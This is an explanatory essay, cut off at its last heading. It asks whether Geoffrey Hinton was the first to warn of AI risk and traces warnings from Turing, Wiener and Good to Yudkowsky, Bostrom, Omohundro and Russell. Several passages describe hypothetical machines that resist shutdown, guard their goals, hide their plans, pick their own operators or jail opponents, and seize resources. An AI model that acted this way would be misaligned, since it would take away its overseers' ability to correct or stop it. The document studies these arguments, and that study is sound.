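# Was Geoffrey Hinton the first to warn of AI risk?

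## What was reported in May 2023, and what "first to warn" could mean

Geoffrey Hinton, whom journalists call the "godfather of AI", is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research underlies the chatbots and image generators of the 2020s. He studies neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. He began working on them in 1972 as a graduate student in Edinburgh, when few researchers believed in the idea, and continued for fifty years. In 2012 he and two students in Toronto, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that learned to identify common objects in photographs. Google paid $44 million for the company the three had started, and Hinton worked there half time for the next ten years. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and received a Nobel Prize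 in Physics in 2024.

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Hinton, then 75, was leaving Google and feared that AI might come to threaten humanity. News outlets in many countries ran the story within a day or so, and it left an impression that he was the first to raise the danger. Hinton's own account and the body text of the main reports contradict that impression.

### The resignation and the interviews

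Cade Metz, the Times reporter, had interviewed Hinton at his Toronto home the week before. Hinton told him that he had quit so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and that a part of him now regretted his life's work. He expected a flood of false photos, videos and text, then the loss of routine office jobs. Further in the future, he feared autonomous weapons and systems that write and run their own code and behave in ways nobody foresaw. He thought that competition between Google and Microsoft was speeding all this up, and that companies should not build larger systems until they understood whether they could control them.

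His reasons for leaving were more mixed than the headlines suggested. On the day of the story, he denied on Twitter that he had left to criticise Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly", as DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction quotes him explaining that he was "just correcting a nuance" in the Times account. In The Spectator's *'We may be history'* (2023), he gave three motives: at 75 he found technical work harder, his praise of Google would carry more weight from outside, and employees of any company censor themselves. A year later, he told interviewers from the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn. He was also less contrite than the coverage implied. He told The Spectator, "I don't really have regrets," and said the decision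 to work on AI was wise at the time.

In the interviews that followed, he told the BBC that some of the dangers of chatbots were "quite scary", and told Reuters that AI might be a more urgent threat than climate change. Two days after the Times story, he spoke at EmTech Digital, a technology conference. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes him as saying there, "I'm sounding the alarm, saying we have to worry about this." By late 2023 he had received more than a thousand interview requests, according to Toronto Life's profile, *Rage Against the Machine*. He had also dined with the Canadian prime minister, taken a call from a vice-president of the European Commission, briefed advisers in Downing Street and talked with the White House.

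Hinton had spoken publicly about human extinction before May 2023. On 25 March, while he still worked at Google, CBS (2023) released an interview in which the journalist Brook Silva-Braga asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He laughed, said the chance was somewhere between zero and 100 percent, and added that it was "not inconceivable". A transcript posted on the forum LessWrong, *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023*, shows that he had just been talking about Vladimir Putin and autonomous weapons and went on to worry about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible". At that point he was still talking mostly about what people would do with the technology.

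### How the reports worded it

Metz presented Hinton as one critic among many, writing in his second paragraph that Hinton had "officially joined a growing chorus of critics". Further down, he described two open letters from that spring, neither of which Hinton had signed. In one, known as the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute asked in March for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. The other came from 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society.

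The Associated Press was blunter in its report of 2 May, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers*. It began by saying that sounding alarms about AI had become "a popular pastime", and named the industrialist Elon Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the retired statesman Henry Kissinger. The agency singled out Hinton because the concerns of insiders in AI research were drawing particular attention, but it noted that Bengio, another insider, had signed the pause letter in March. In a second story, published by WHYY as *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*, the Associated Press wrote that he was "not alone in his concerns". The trade newsletter item *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* used the same image as Metz, describing Hinton as joining a "chorus of AI insiders".

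In Fortune, Prakash (2023), *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, led with Hinton's resignation, his regret and the "bad actors". The Independent's profile, *Geoffrey Hinton*, carried a headline about a warning that "has shaken the world". A week after the resignation, Daniel (2023), *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, described a "Paul Revere–esque campaign". In 1775 Revere rode through the Massachusetts countryside to warn that British troops were on the march, so the comparison casts Hinton as bringing news to people who have not yet heard it.

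An Agence France-Presse story attributed to Hinton a phrase that, in Metz's article, comes from the pause letter. In the version published as The Daily Star's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google*, Hinton tells the Times that advances in AI pose "profound risks to society and humanity". The summary lines above the agency's story in the South China Morning Post, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton quits Google to warn the world*, repeat the attribution. The error probably came from condensing a long article, but it credited Hinton with a warning that more than 1,000 other people had already signed.

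No major news report is known to have said outright that Hinton was the first to warn. Toronto Life wrote that "Hinton wasn't the first person to prophesy an AI apocalypse" and mentioned Musk as a predecessor. It added that few AI experts had taken the idea of extreme harm in the near future seriously, and that "Hinton changed that".

Readers could get the impression that Hinton was the first to warn of AI risk without anyone claiming it. The articles mentioned people who had warned earlier, but someone who read only the headlines saw one man, a resignation and a warning. "Godfather" suggests a person who was there at the start of the technology, and readers could easily assume that he was also the first to worry about it. Few members of the public had any earlier picture of Hinton. The Independent observed that until that week people had mostly known him through the technologies he helped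 to produce. Many of them probably first heard of him and his argument on the same day.

The story was also partly new, because Hinton had changed his mind. When someone of his standing does that, it is news even if the belief he adopts is old. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told Toronto Life that the warning was a "thunderclap", because people in the debate rarely change sides. The University of Toronto, introducing its own interview, described Hinton as "suddenly warning about existential threats". Hinton's warning was sudden, but a newcomer to the subject could easily think the threat itself had just been discovered.

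Later coverage kept focusing on Hinton. When he won the Nobel Prize, Confino (2024) called him the front man "of alarm" in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*. In a book excerpt that Fortune (2026) published, the journalist Robert Wright contrasted the "ebullient advocate" he had interviewed in 1983 with the "somber sage" of today. The podcast page *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025) suggests that he may now be more famous for leaving Google and campaigning than for his research. In autumn 2026, the "godfather" epithet was still in use in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, and Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. Ma's article appeared ten days after Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators.

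### The dangers in question

The reports of May 2023 grouped together several dangers with different histories, and who warned first varies by danger.

Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use AI for bad ends, such as forging videos to swing an election. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals people did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, the transcript of a New Yorker radio programme from November 2023, Hinton called the two worries "very distinct" and said they have quite different solutions. The line that Prakash's headline picked up in May, about how hard it is to stop "bad actors", concerns misuse.

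Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and poor working conditions. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that a number of researchers had "long expressed concerns" about racial and gender bias in AI. Some of them objected to the attention that Hinton's more distant fears received.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, whatever the cause. Both loss of control over AI and misuse of it could be existential. Hinton has raised the possibility of misuse by a small group that uses AI to design a deadly virus. But when he speaks of "the existential threat", he nearly always means loss of control.

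That fear usually concerns superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human at almost all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills in his definition, which Web Summit's *Godfather of AI* quotes in its account of a 2023 talk by Hinton. One proposed route to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which a machine that can design better machines sets off rapid, repeated improvement. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Hinton thinks it is hard because of instrumental subgoals, which are aims such as gaining control or avoiding shutdown that help with almost any final goal.

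### Hinton's own account

In the New Yorker programme, Hinton told the magazine's Joshua Rothman, "I'm a latecomer to worrying about the risks," and said that other people had talked about them much more than he had. In the spring he had told Metz that "a few people believed" machines could get smarter than people, while most thought it was a long way off. He had agreed with the majority and thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more.

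He repeated the point in June 2025 on Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, saying that he had been "quite slow to understand some of the risks" (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). He said that other people had recognised 20 years earlier that AI might become smarter than humans, but that he had seen this as a real and fairly near risk only in the past few years. The episode title nevertheless included the words "I Tried to Warn Them", which suggest an early warning that nobody heeded.

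A conversation from 2015 supports his account. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes the two men talking after Hinton's keynote at a Royal Society conference in London. Bostrom had recently published *Superintelligence*, a best-selling book on the danger that such machines might pose. Hinton told him that he did not expect AI to be achieved for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton replied, "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people." He believed that agencies such as the US National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery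 is too sweet". He was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the effort to build the atomic bomb and said that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and do it.

Hinton's fear in that exchange was of misuse, and he had held it for a long time. In the 1980s he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because, he said, he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, and he has long opposed what he calls robot soldiers. But he had also thought about control. When Khatchadourian asked him that day whether people could control an AI, he compared it to a child controlling its parents. A mother's biology lets her baby control her, he said, but otherwise there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling" more intelligent ones. Eight years later he made the same comparison to The Spectator, this time as part of an urgent warning. He said he had "always kind of ignored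 the existential threat before". The 2015 remark suggests that "ignored" is accurate, because he already doubted that people could control a smarter machine but did not expect to see one.

His estimate of the date changed. He has given different accounts of the older estimate. He told CBS it was 20 to 50 years and the Times that it was 30 to 50 or longer, and in Rothman's telling it was perhaps a hundred. On any of these estimates, the problem was far enough off for other people to solve. In March 2023 he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and in May he told The Spectator that machines might surpass people in 20 years, or in five.

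He has given two main reasons for the revision. First, he was shocked that a Google language model called PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. Second, he had been trying to design a system that would use less energy by working more like the brain, but it performed worse as it became more brain-like. He concluded that digital systems have an advantage that brains lack, because thousands of identical copies of a network can each train on different data and immediately share what they learn. He told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned (reported in Fortune, 2023). He told The Spectator that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed brains were better.

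Hinton's emphasis on extinction in 2023 was also deliberate. He told the University of Edinburgh interviewers that he focused on the existential threat because people already recognised the other dangers, while many dismissed this one as science fiction. That choice makes sense for someone supporting a disputed idea, and he did not present the idea as his own discovery.

### Four meanings of the claim

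Toronto Life wrote that Hinton was not the first to prophesy disaster and that he changed how experts received the prophecy. These claims can both be true, because one is about when he warned and the other is about his effect on experts. "Hinton was the first to warn about AI" can mean any of the following.

- Hinton was the first to state the danger, that is, to argue publicly that machines might escape human control or bring about humanity's end. A single earlier publication is enough to refute this.
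- Hinton was the first AI insider to state it. Here the answer depends on who counts as an insider, and on whether a passing remark counts as a warning or only a sustained argument does.
- Hinton was the first to warn of any harm from AI, with misuse and present harms included. This is the widest version, and it takes in people who never wrote a word about superintelligence.
- Hinton was the first to be widely heard. This is a claim about audiences, so the evidence for it lies in news coverage, opinion polls and the behaviour of governments, and the answer may be a matter of degree.

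## Early statements of the danger: Turing, Wiener and Good

Others stated the danger at least 72 years before Hinton did. In 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing said in a talk that people should expect machines to take control. Norbert Wiener argued in 1960 that fast machines could do great damage by pursuing the wrong purpose, and I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people would design still cleverer ones. All three had worked on the mathematics or the building of early computers, but only parts of their reasoning match Hinton's.

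### Turing's two talks

Turing had set out the theory of the programmable computer before the Second World War. In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", one of two talks he gave on the subject in 1951, he supposed that people could build thinking machines and asked what would follow. He thought that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early writing on the danger, lists the passage as an argument that machines might take over soon after they could think. Turing's remark about conversation also loosely anticipates Hinton's point that copies of a digital network can share what they learn.

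Turing did not present the idea as new. He said that machines would take over in the way described in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 satirical novel. In his 1863 essay "Darwin among the Machines", Butler had already predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" and called for "war to the death" against them.

The BBC broadcast Turing's other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, in May 1951. Most of it concerns whether a computer could behave like a brain. Turing argued that a digital computer can imitate any machine whose behaviour it can calculate, so if a brain is a machine of that kind, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He admitted that one could reasonably challenge the assumptions. The computer would probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and nobody knew how to write the program. He still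 thought that by the end of the century a machine would probably be able to answer typed questions so well that people would struggle to tell it from a person.

Near the end he discussed why people disliked the idea. If a machine could think, it might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would feel greatly humbled. He compared this to the theoretical possibility of being superseded by the pig or the rat, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote".

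These remarks are milder than the line about taking control. Turing introduced them as "irrational arguments" against thinking machines, meaning that they explained why people disliked the idea but didn't show that such machines were impossible. He mentioned humiliation and being superseded, but not extermination. He proposed no precautions beyond the power switch and ended by recommending the research as a way to find out how people think. But he also said the danger was "certainly something which can give us anxiety", and he declined to offer the usual comfort that machines would always lack some human ability.

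Later writers have sometimes merged the two talks. *Mocking AI Panic*, an essay on present-day fears of AI, quotes the thousand-year estimate and uses "And then, he said," to introduce the sentence about machines taking control. That sentence comes from the other talk, where Turing gave no date except "at some stage".

### Wiener's argument about speed and purpose

Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In May 1960, *Science* published his article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, adapted from a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. In it, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He wrote that people who held this belief concluded that they could always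 step in and change what a machine was doing, and so they dismissed Butler's prediction.

His main evidence was a program that played checkers on IBM computers. A simple program of this type scores each possible move by adding up fixed weights for things such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. The learning version also periodically analyzed past games and changed the weights to those that best fitted the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer with a strategy whose details he had not chosen.

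Wiener thought machines could cause trouble without being more intelligent than people, because they were already much faster over a limited range of tasks. People may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, but if understanding it takes longer than the machine's task, it comes too late to be of use, just as a driver may hit a wall before he can react to seeing it. A working off switch does not solve this problem, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

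When people cannot intervene in time, Wiener wrote, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they "really desire". He gave the example of an automatic bottle factory told to produce as much as possible. It might bankrupt its owner by making bottles he could not sell before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

His more serious example was a learning machine that decides when to fire missiles. Like the checkers program, it would have to learn from experience, but it could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. Weapons also change too fast for old experience to remain useful. The programmers would therefore have to train it on a war game, which needs rules for deciding who has won. Wiener did not say what the rules might be, but if they gave many points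 for destroying enemy bases and deducted only a few for losing one's own cities, the machine would learn to sacrifice the cities. Because of this flaw in the scoring, it might follow its instructions and win "a nominal victory on points" while losing everything the country cares about, including its survival.

Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He suggested that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters, and that Butler's catastrophe came nearer as machines improved. He came closest here to describing machines that might resist their owners, though he relied on an analogy with people who had wishes of their own. He also expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level of thinking for a long time.

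### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, the programmer whom the checkers machine had beaten, replied in Science on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the core of his answer. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote. He argued that it has no will and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, it produces only what people have put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are those its programmer "specified in advance", or subsidiary ones it derives from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

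This is a fair answer to the comparison with slaves, and it challenges Wiener's claim that machines show originality, but it does not address his points about speed and purpose. The machine in the bottle factory has no intention except the one its owner specified, and carrying out that intention ruins him. Wiener had brought up genies himself, but to make a different point, that magic in stories grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A machine without a will could carry out a badly worded instruction just as literally.

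Turing had dealt with a version of Samuel's objection nine years earlier. Ada Lovelace had written in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order. But he pointed out that people need not know the consequences of their orders, any more than a person who plants a seed has to understand germination.

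Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had seen no great harm in computers. Samuel wrote that Wiener had afterwards developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. But Wiener's views had changed less than this suggests. In the 1952 passage that Samuel quotes, Wiener wrote that machines were dangerous because of "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because of any "independent will". The bottle factory and the war game are dangerous for the same reason.

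### Good and the intelligence explosion

Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, when the two men also talked about intelligent machines. His argument grew partly out of an interest in neural networks. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) takes its title from the perceptron, an early neural network that could learn simple visual patterns. He wrote there that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. It might lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", so the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Hinton began his research thirteen years later.

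Good developed the idea in talks in 1962 and 1963 and then in his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that an intelligence explosion would follow from this definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine must be far better at it than any person. Since people managed to build that machine, a better designer should be able to build a better one. The new machine would be a better designer still, and the process would repeat until human intelligence was "left far behind".

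Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his definition does not prove this. It shows that the machine would be a better designer than people are, but not how much each improvement would add or how long it would take. If each new machine gained half as much as the one before, the improvements could continue forever and still total less than twice the first gain. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink too quickly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later analysed Good's argument in this way, asking what growth results when intelligence is used to produce more intelligence.

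Good also had an economic argument for expecting such a machine. A colleague had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that it would be uneconomical, but thought one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for about twice the cost. He considered it "more probable than not" that somebody would do so within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*), but nobody did.

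In the paper's best-known sentence, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how ...". People often leave out this condition, and the version in the organism.earth collection omits it too, but a blog post, flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, reprints the whole passage. Good did not claim to know how to control such a machine, and he expected to have to ask it. But its answer would be useful only if it were already willing to answer honestly. People would therefore need some control over the machine before they could learn from it how to control it, and Good did not explain how they would get it. He added that it was "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction".

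Good's paper warned of the danger, but it also argued for building the machine. It opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine," and most of what follows is a theory of how the brain works that might help people build one. Good expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He wrote that it would create social problems but might also solve them, along with the problems that microbes and people had caused. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote a book on the dangers of AI, connects this hope with Good's wartime work, when computing machines helped defeat a mortal enemy. Someone who accepted Good's opening sentence would want to speed up the research, whereas Hinton in 2023 wanted companies to hold back.

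Good later became more pessimistic. The evidence is a short autobiographical note, written in the third person, which Barrat quotes at length in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good wrote it in 1998, when he received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award. In the note, he recalled his sentence about the survival of man and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony. Barrat obtained it after Good's death from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years.

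The report therefore depends on one document from one source, but the wording is Good's own and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. Good had already named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, so Barrat, who shares his pessimism, overstates the change when he calls it a "U-turn". Good changed his view of which outcome was more likely, and even in 1998 he only "suspects" it. The note had no influence on the debate while he was alive, because hardly anyone knew about it.

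### Priority, and what was missing

These texts show that Hinton was not the first to state the danger in any of its versions. Turing predicted loss of control in 1951, Good wrote of human extermination in 1959, and Wiener explained in 1960 how a machine that works properly could still cause a disaster. It is harder to say who was first. Turing credited Butler, and the mathematician John von Neumann anticipated the intelligence explosion in a 1949 lecture, where he said that machines above a certain level of complexity might build ever more complex ones in a process that could "become explosive". Muehlhauser concludes that the ideas developed gradually over many decades as they passed from person to person.

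Such warnings were not confined to specialists. In October 1964, the business magazine Fortune published a feature by Gilbert Burck. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) began by observing that humans had always feared being destroyed by their own devices, and mentioned Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice.

None of the three gave a developed account of why a capable machine would resist correction. Turing mentioned the power switch without asking whether a machine would let anyone use it. In Wiener's account, the machine's owners fail to switch it off because they notice the problem too late. Good came closest, in a 1970 paper that Muehlhauser quotes. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace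 the operators with robots, so that nobody was left to switch it off. It could have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they do with politicians.

This explains how a machine might avoid being switched off, but Good assumed that it would try to. Samuel could still have replied that a machine has only the goals its programmer specified. Researchers answered that objection decades later by arguing that avoiding shutdown is an instrumental subgoal.

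The early writers also had no machine on which to test their fears. Turing wrote about a computer far larger than any that existed, and Good wrote about one that nobody knew how to design. Wiener could point to a program that had learned to beat its maker, but it played only checkers, and he noted that it was still clumsy in the endgame.

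## The modern case, and whether Hinton was the first AI insider to make it

Samuel had objected that a machine has only the goals its programmer gives it. Between 2001 and 2019, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Steve Omohundro and Stuart Russell largely accepted this and argued that a very capable machine would be dangerous anyway. Hinton's 2023 argument has the same structure, and its main premises were already in print. Well-known AI researchers had also warned of losing control before he did.

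### Intelligence does not bring human values with it

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky observed that stories about AI usually concern a clash of wills, in which machines are slaves that may revolt or allies that may betray humans. He thought such stories reflected human instincts. Evolution made people selfish, he argued, but an AI would be selfish or kind only if something in its design made it so. Its designers would therefore have to build kindness in.

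He didn't think they could do this with a list of prohibitions. He considered a case in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. A sceptic might use this story to argue that no short definition of good behaviour is safe. Yudkowsky answered that the story is persuasive only because everyone who hears it can tell that the outcome is bad. At this stage he was fairly hopeful, and thought that an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements, and wanted to learn from them, could correct its programmers' mistakes.

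Yudkowsky (2006) developed the argument in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press in 2008. He argued that people tend to assume other highly intelligent minds would resemble the only kind they know, but two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He also described the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", which is to conclude that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. The machine might have no reason to bake any. He thought the claim that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity and therefore would made the same mistake. He concluded that builders must deliberately choose a machine whose effects they can vouch for. If they get its aims wrong, it can kill people without hating them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something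 else".

Yudkowsky was a poorer judge of the technology. He compared the belief that layered neural networks trained by backpropagation would be intelligent to alchemy. Backpropagation adjusts each connection in a network according to its share of the error. Hinton helped popularise the method in the 1980s, and companies now use it to train chatbots. But Yudkowsky also gave a warning that applies well to large neural networks, that researchers might keep adding working algorithms without understanding the combined system and still trust it to be friendly.

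### The paperclip machine

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it judges every plan by how many paperclips it expects the plan to produce. At first it improves the factory, as the owner wanted. But more metal, energy and money would let it make more paperclips, and its goal has no upper limit, so it always has reason to acquire more. People use land and materials that could go into paperclips, and they might switch the machine off or change its goal, which would mean fewer paperclips. The machine therefore has reason to stop them, and to hide its plans until it can. In Bostrom's example, it eventually turns the earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories. It may understand that the owner never wanted this, but doing what the owner wants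 is not its goal.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that asking the machine for only a million paperclips might not fix the problem. The machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, and if nothing else matters to it, it has reason to use any amount of resources to check again.

In 2003 Bostrom, like Good, combined a warning about superintelligence with an argument for building it. He recommended developing it "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought a superintelligence with friendly goals would keep those goals, since changing them would defeat them, and that it could help humanity survive other dangers, such as weapons built with advanced nanotechnology.

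### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that the problem does not depend on an odd goal such as making paperclips. His March 2008 talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), used the example of a chess-playing robot. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so by its own standard it should prevent that. More computing power would help it play better, so it should try to get more, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it harms in the process. It should also protect its goal from changes, because a future version with a different goal would not play chess. Omohundro said that without very careful design, such a robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

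This answers Samuel without giving the robot a will of its own in any mysterious sense. The programmer specified only chess, and the robot derives the instrumental subgoals of avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources from that goal. Samuel had allowed for subsidiary intentions of this kind but had not asked what they might be. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, said the robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, and would "develop subgoals" to acquire more. Hinton would also use the word "subgoals".

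The argument applies only to machines that can foresee their own shutdown and do something about it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not resist being unplugged, because it only compared moves on a board and could not represent the plug. Omohundro meant "sufficiently powerful" systems that act in the world, and he expected them to become more consistent in pursuing their goals. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. If it can modify itself, it has a reason to remove the flaw. In 2008, it was still a guess that real AI systems would develop this way.

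In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled that he had expected listeners to ask how to design safe systems, but at some of his lectures people stood up, red in the face, and screamed. He added that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom combined these ideas into two general claims. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of the book, sets out both. The orthogonality thesis holds that, with some exceptions, any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a mind as capable as Einstein's could devote itself to counting blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many final goals lead to the same subgoals, including self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Together they imply that a superintelligence would probably seek power unless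 its designers had chosen its goals very carefully, and that its intelligence would not fix badly chosen goals.

Neither thesis shows that one machine could overpower humanity. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, doubted that one could. He argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills that many people improve, so no single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Bengio suggested in 2015 that AI research might hit a "wall" of growing complexity, leaving computers about as smart as people but with quicker access to knowledge.

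### Russell's diagnosis and remedy

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, traced the problem to the way his own field defined success. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that researchers build machines to achieve fixed objectives, which works only if people can state their objectives completely and correctly, and they usually can't. A mistake in the objective does more harm as the machine becomes more capable. Russell used a robot sent for coffee to show how self-protection could become a subgoal. The robot has reason to protect itself because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

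He proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy people's preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those are and learn about them from human behaviour. A calculation shows why this uncertainty might make a machine accept correction. Suppose a robot is deciding whether to sell its owner's old car. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the sale would please him, which it values at +10, and a 40 percent chance that it would upset him, which it values at −10. Selling the car at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot announces its plan and lets him switch it off, the sale goes ahead only if he wants it, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the robot does best by letting him control the switch. If it were certain that he wanted to sell, it would gain nothing by giving him the choice.

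The result assumes that the owner knows what he wants and acts on it. If the robot thought he might press the switch by mistake, it would gain less from waiting. As it learned more about him, it would also become less uncertain and have less reason to defer. Russell offered a direction for research, and it is at least an answer to Wiener's demand that people be sure of the purpose they put into a machine, since Russell would have the machine treat that purpose as unknown.

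### "Eons away"

In the 2010s, AI researchers who dismissed the danger mostly said it was too distant to worry about. Khatchadourian collected examples in 2015. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, called it ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Another leading researcher compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, accepted that the field would one day have to face the problem, but he thought nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. Hinton agreed with them that AI was far off, and his estimate was 2070 or later.

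Russell replied with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, went for an irritated walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert's confident denial can become outdated overnight, but it is only one case, and AI researchers had also made many promises they did not keep. In a more recent example, from AI itself, Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicted in October 2014 that machines would need at least another twenty years to describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a network that could caption photographs, although Poggio denied that it understood them.

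Bostrom's reply applied even if AI was decades away. He feared that learning to control a superintelligence would take longer than building one, in which case people should start early. His book opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl to protect them. They decide to find an egg first and work out how to tame an owl afterwards. Brundage thought that newspaper articles pointing to the limitations of current AI missed Bostrom's point.

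The objection now looks weak. ChatGPT appeared seven years after Etzioni gave his estimate, and Hinton's change of mind was about timing.

### Hinton's argument, premise by premise

Hinton stated his argument clearly in the New Yorker programme of November 2023, and each step in the WNYC Studios transcript can be compared with earlier work.

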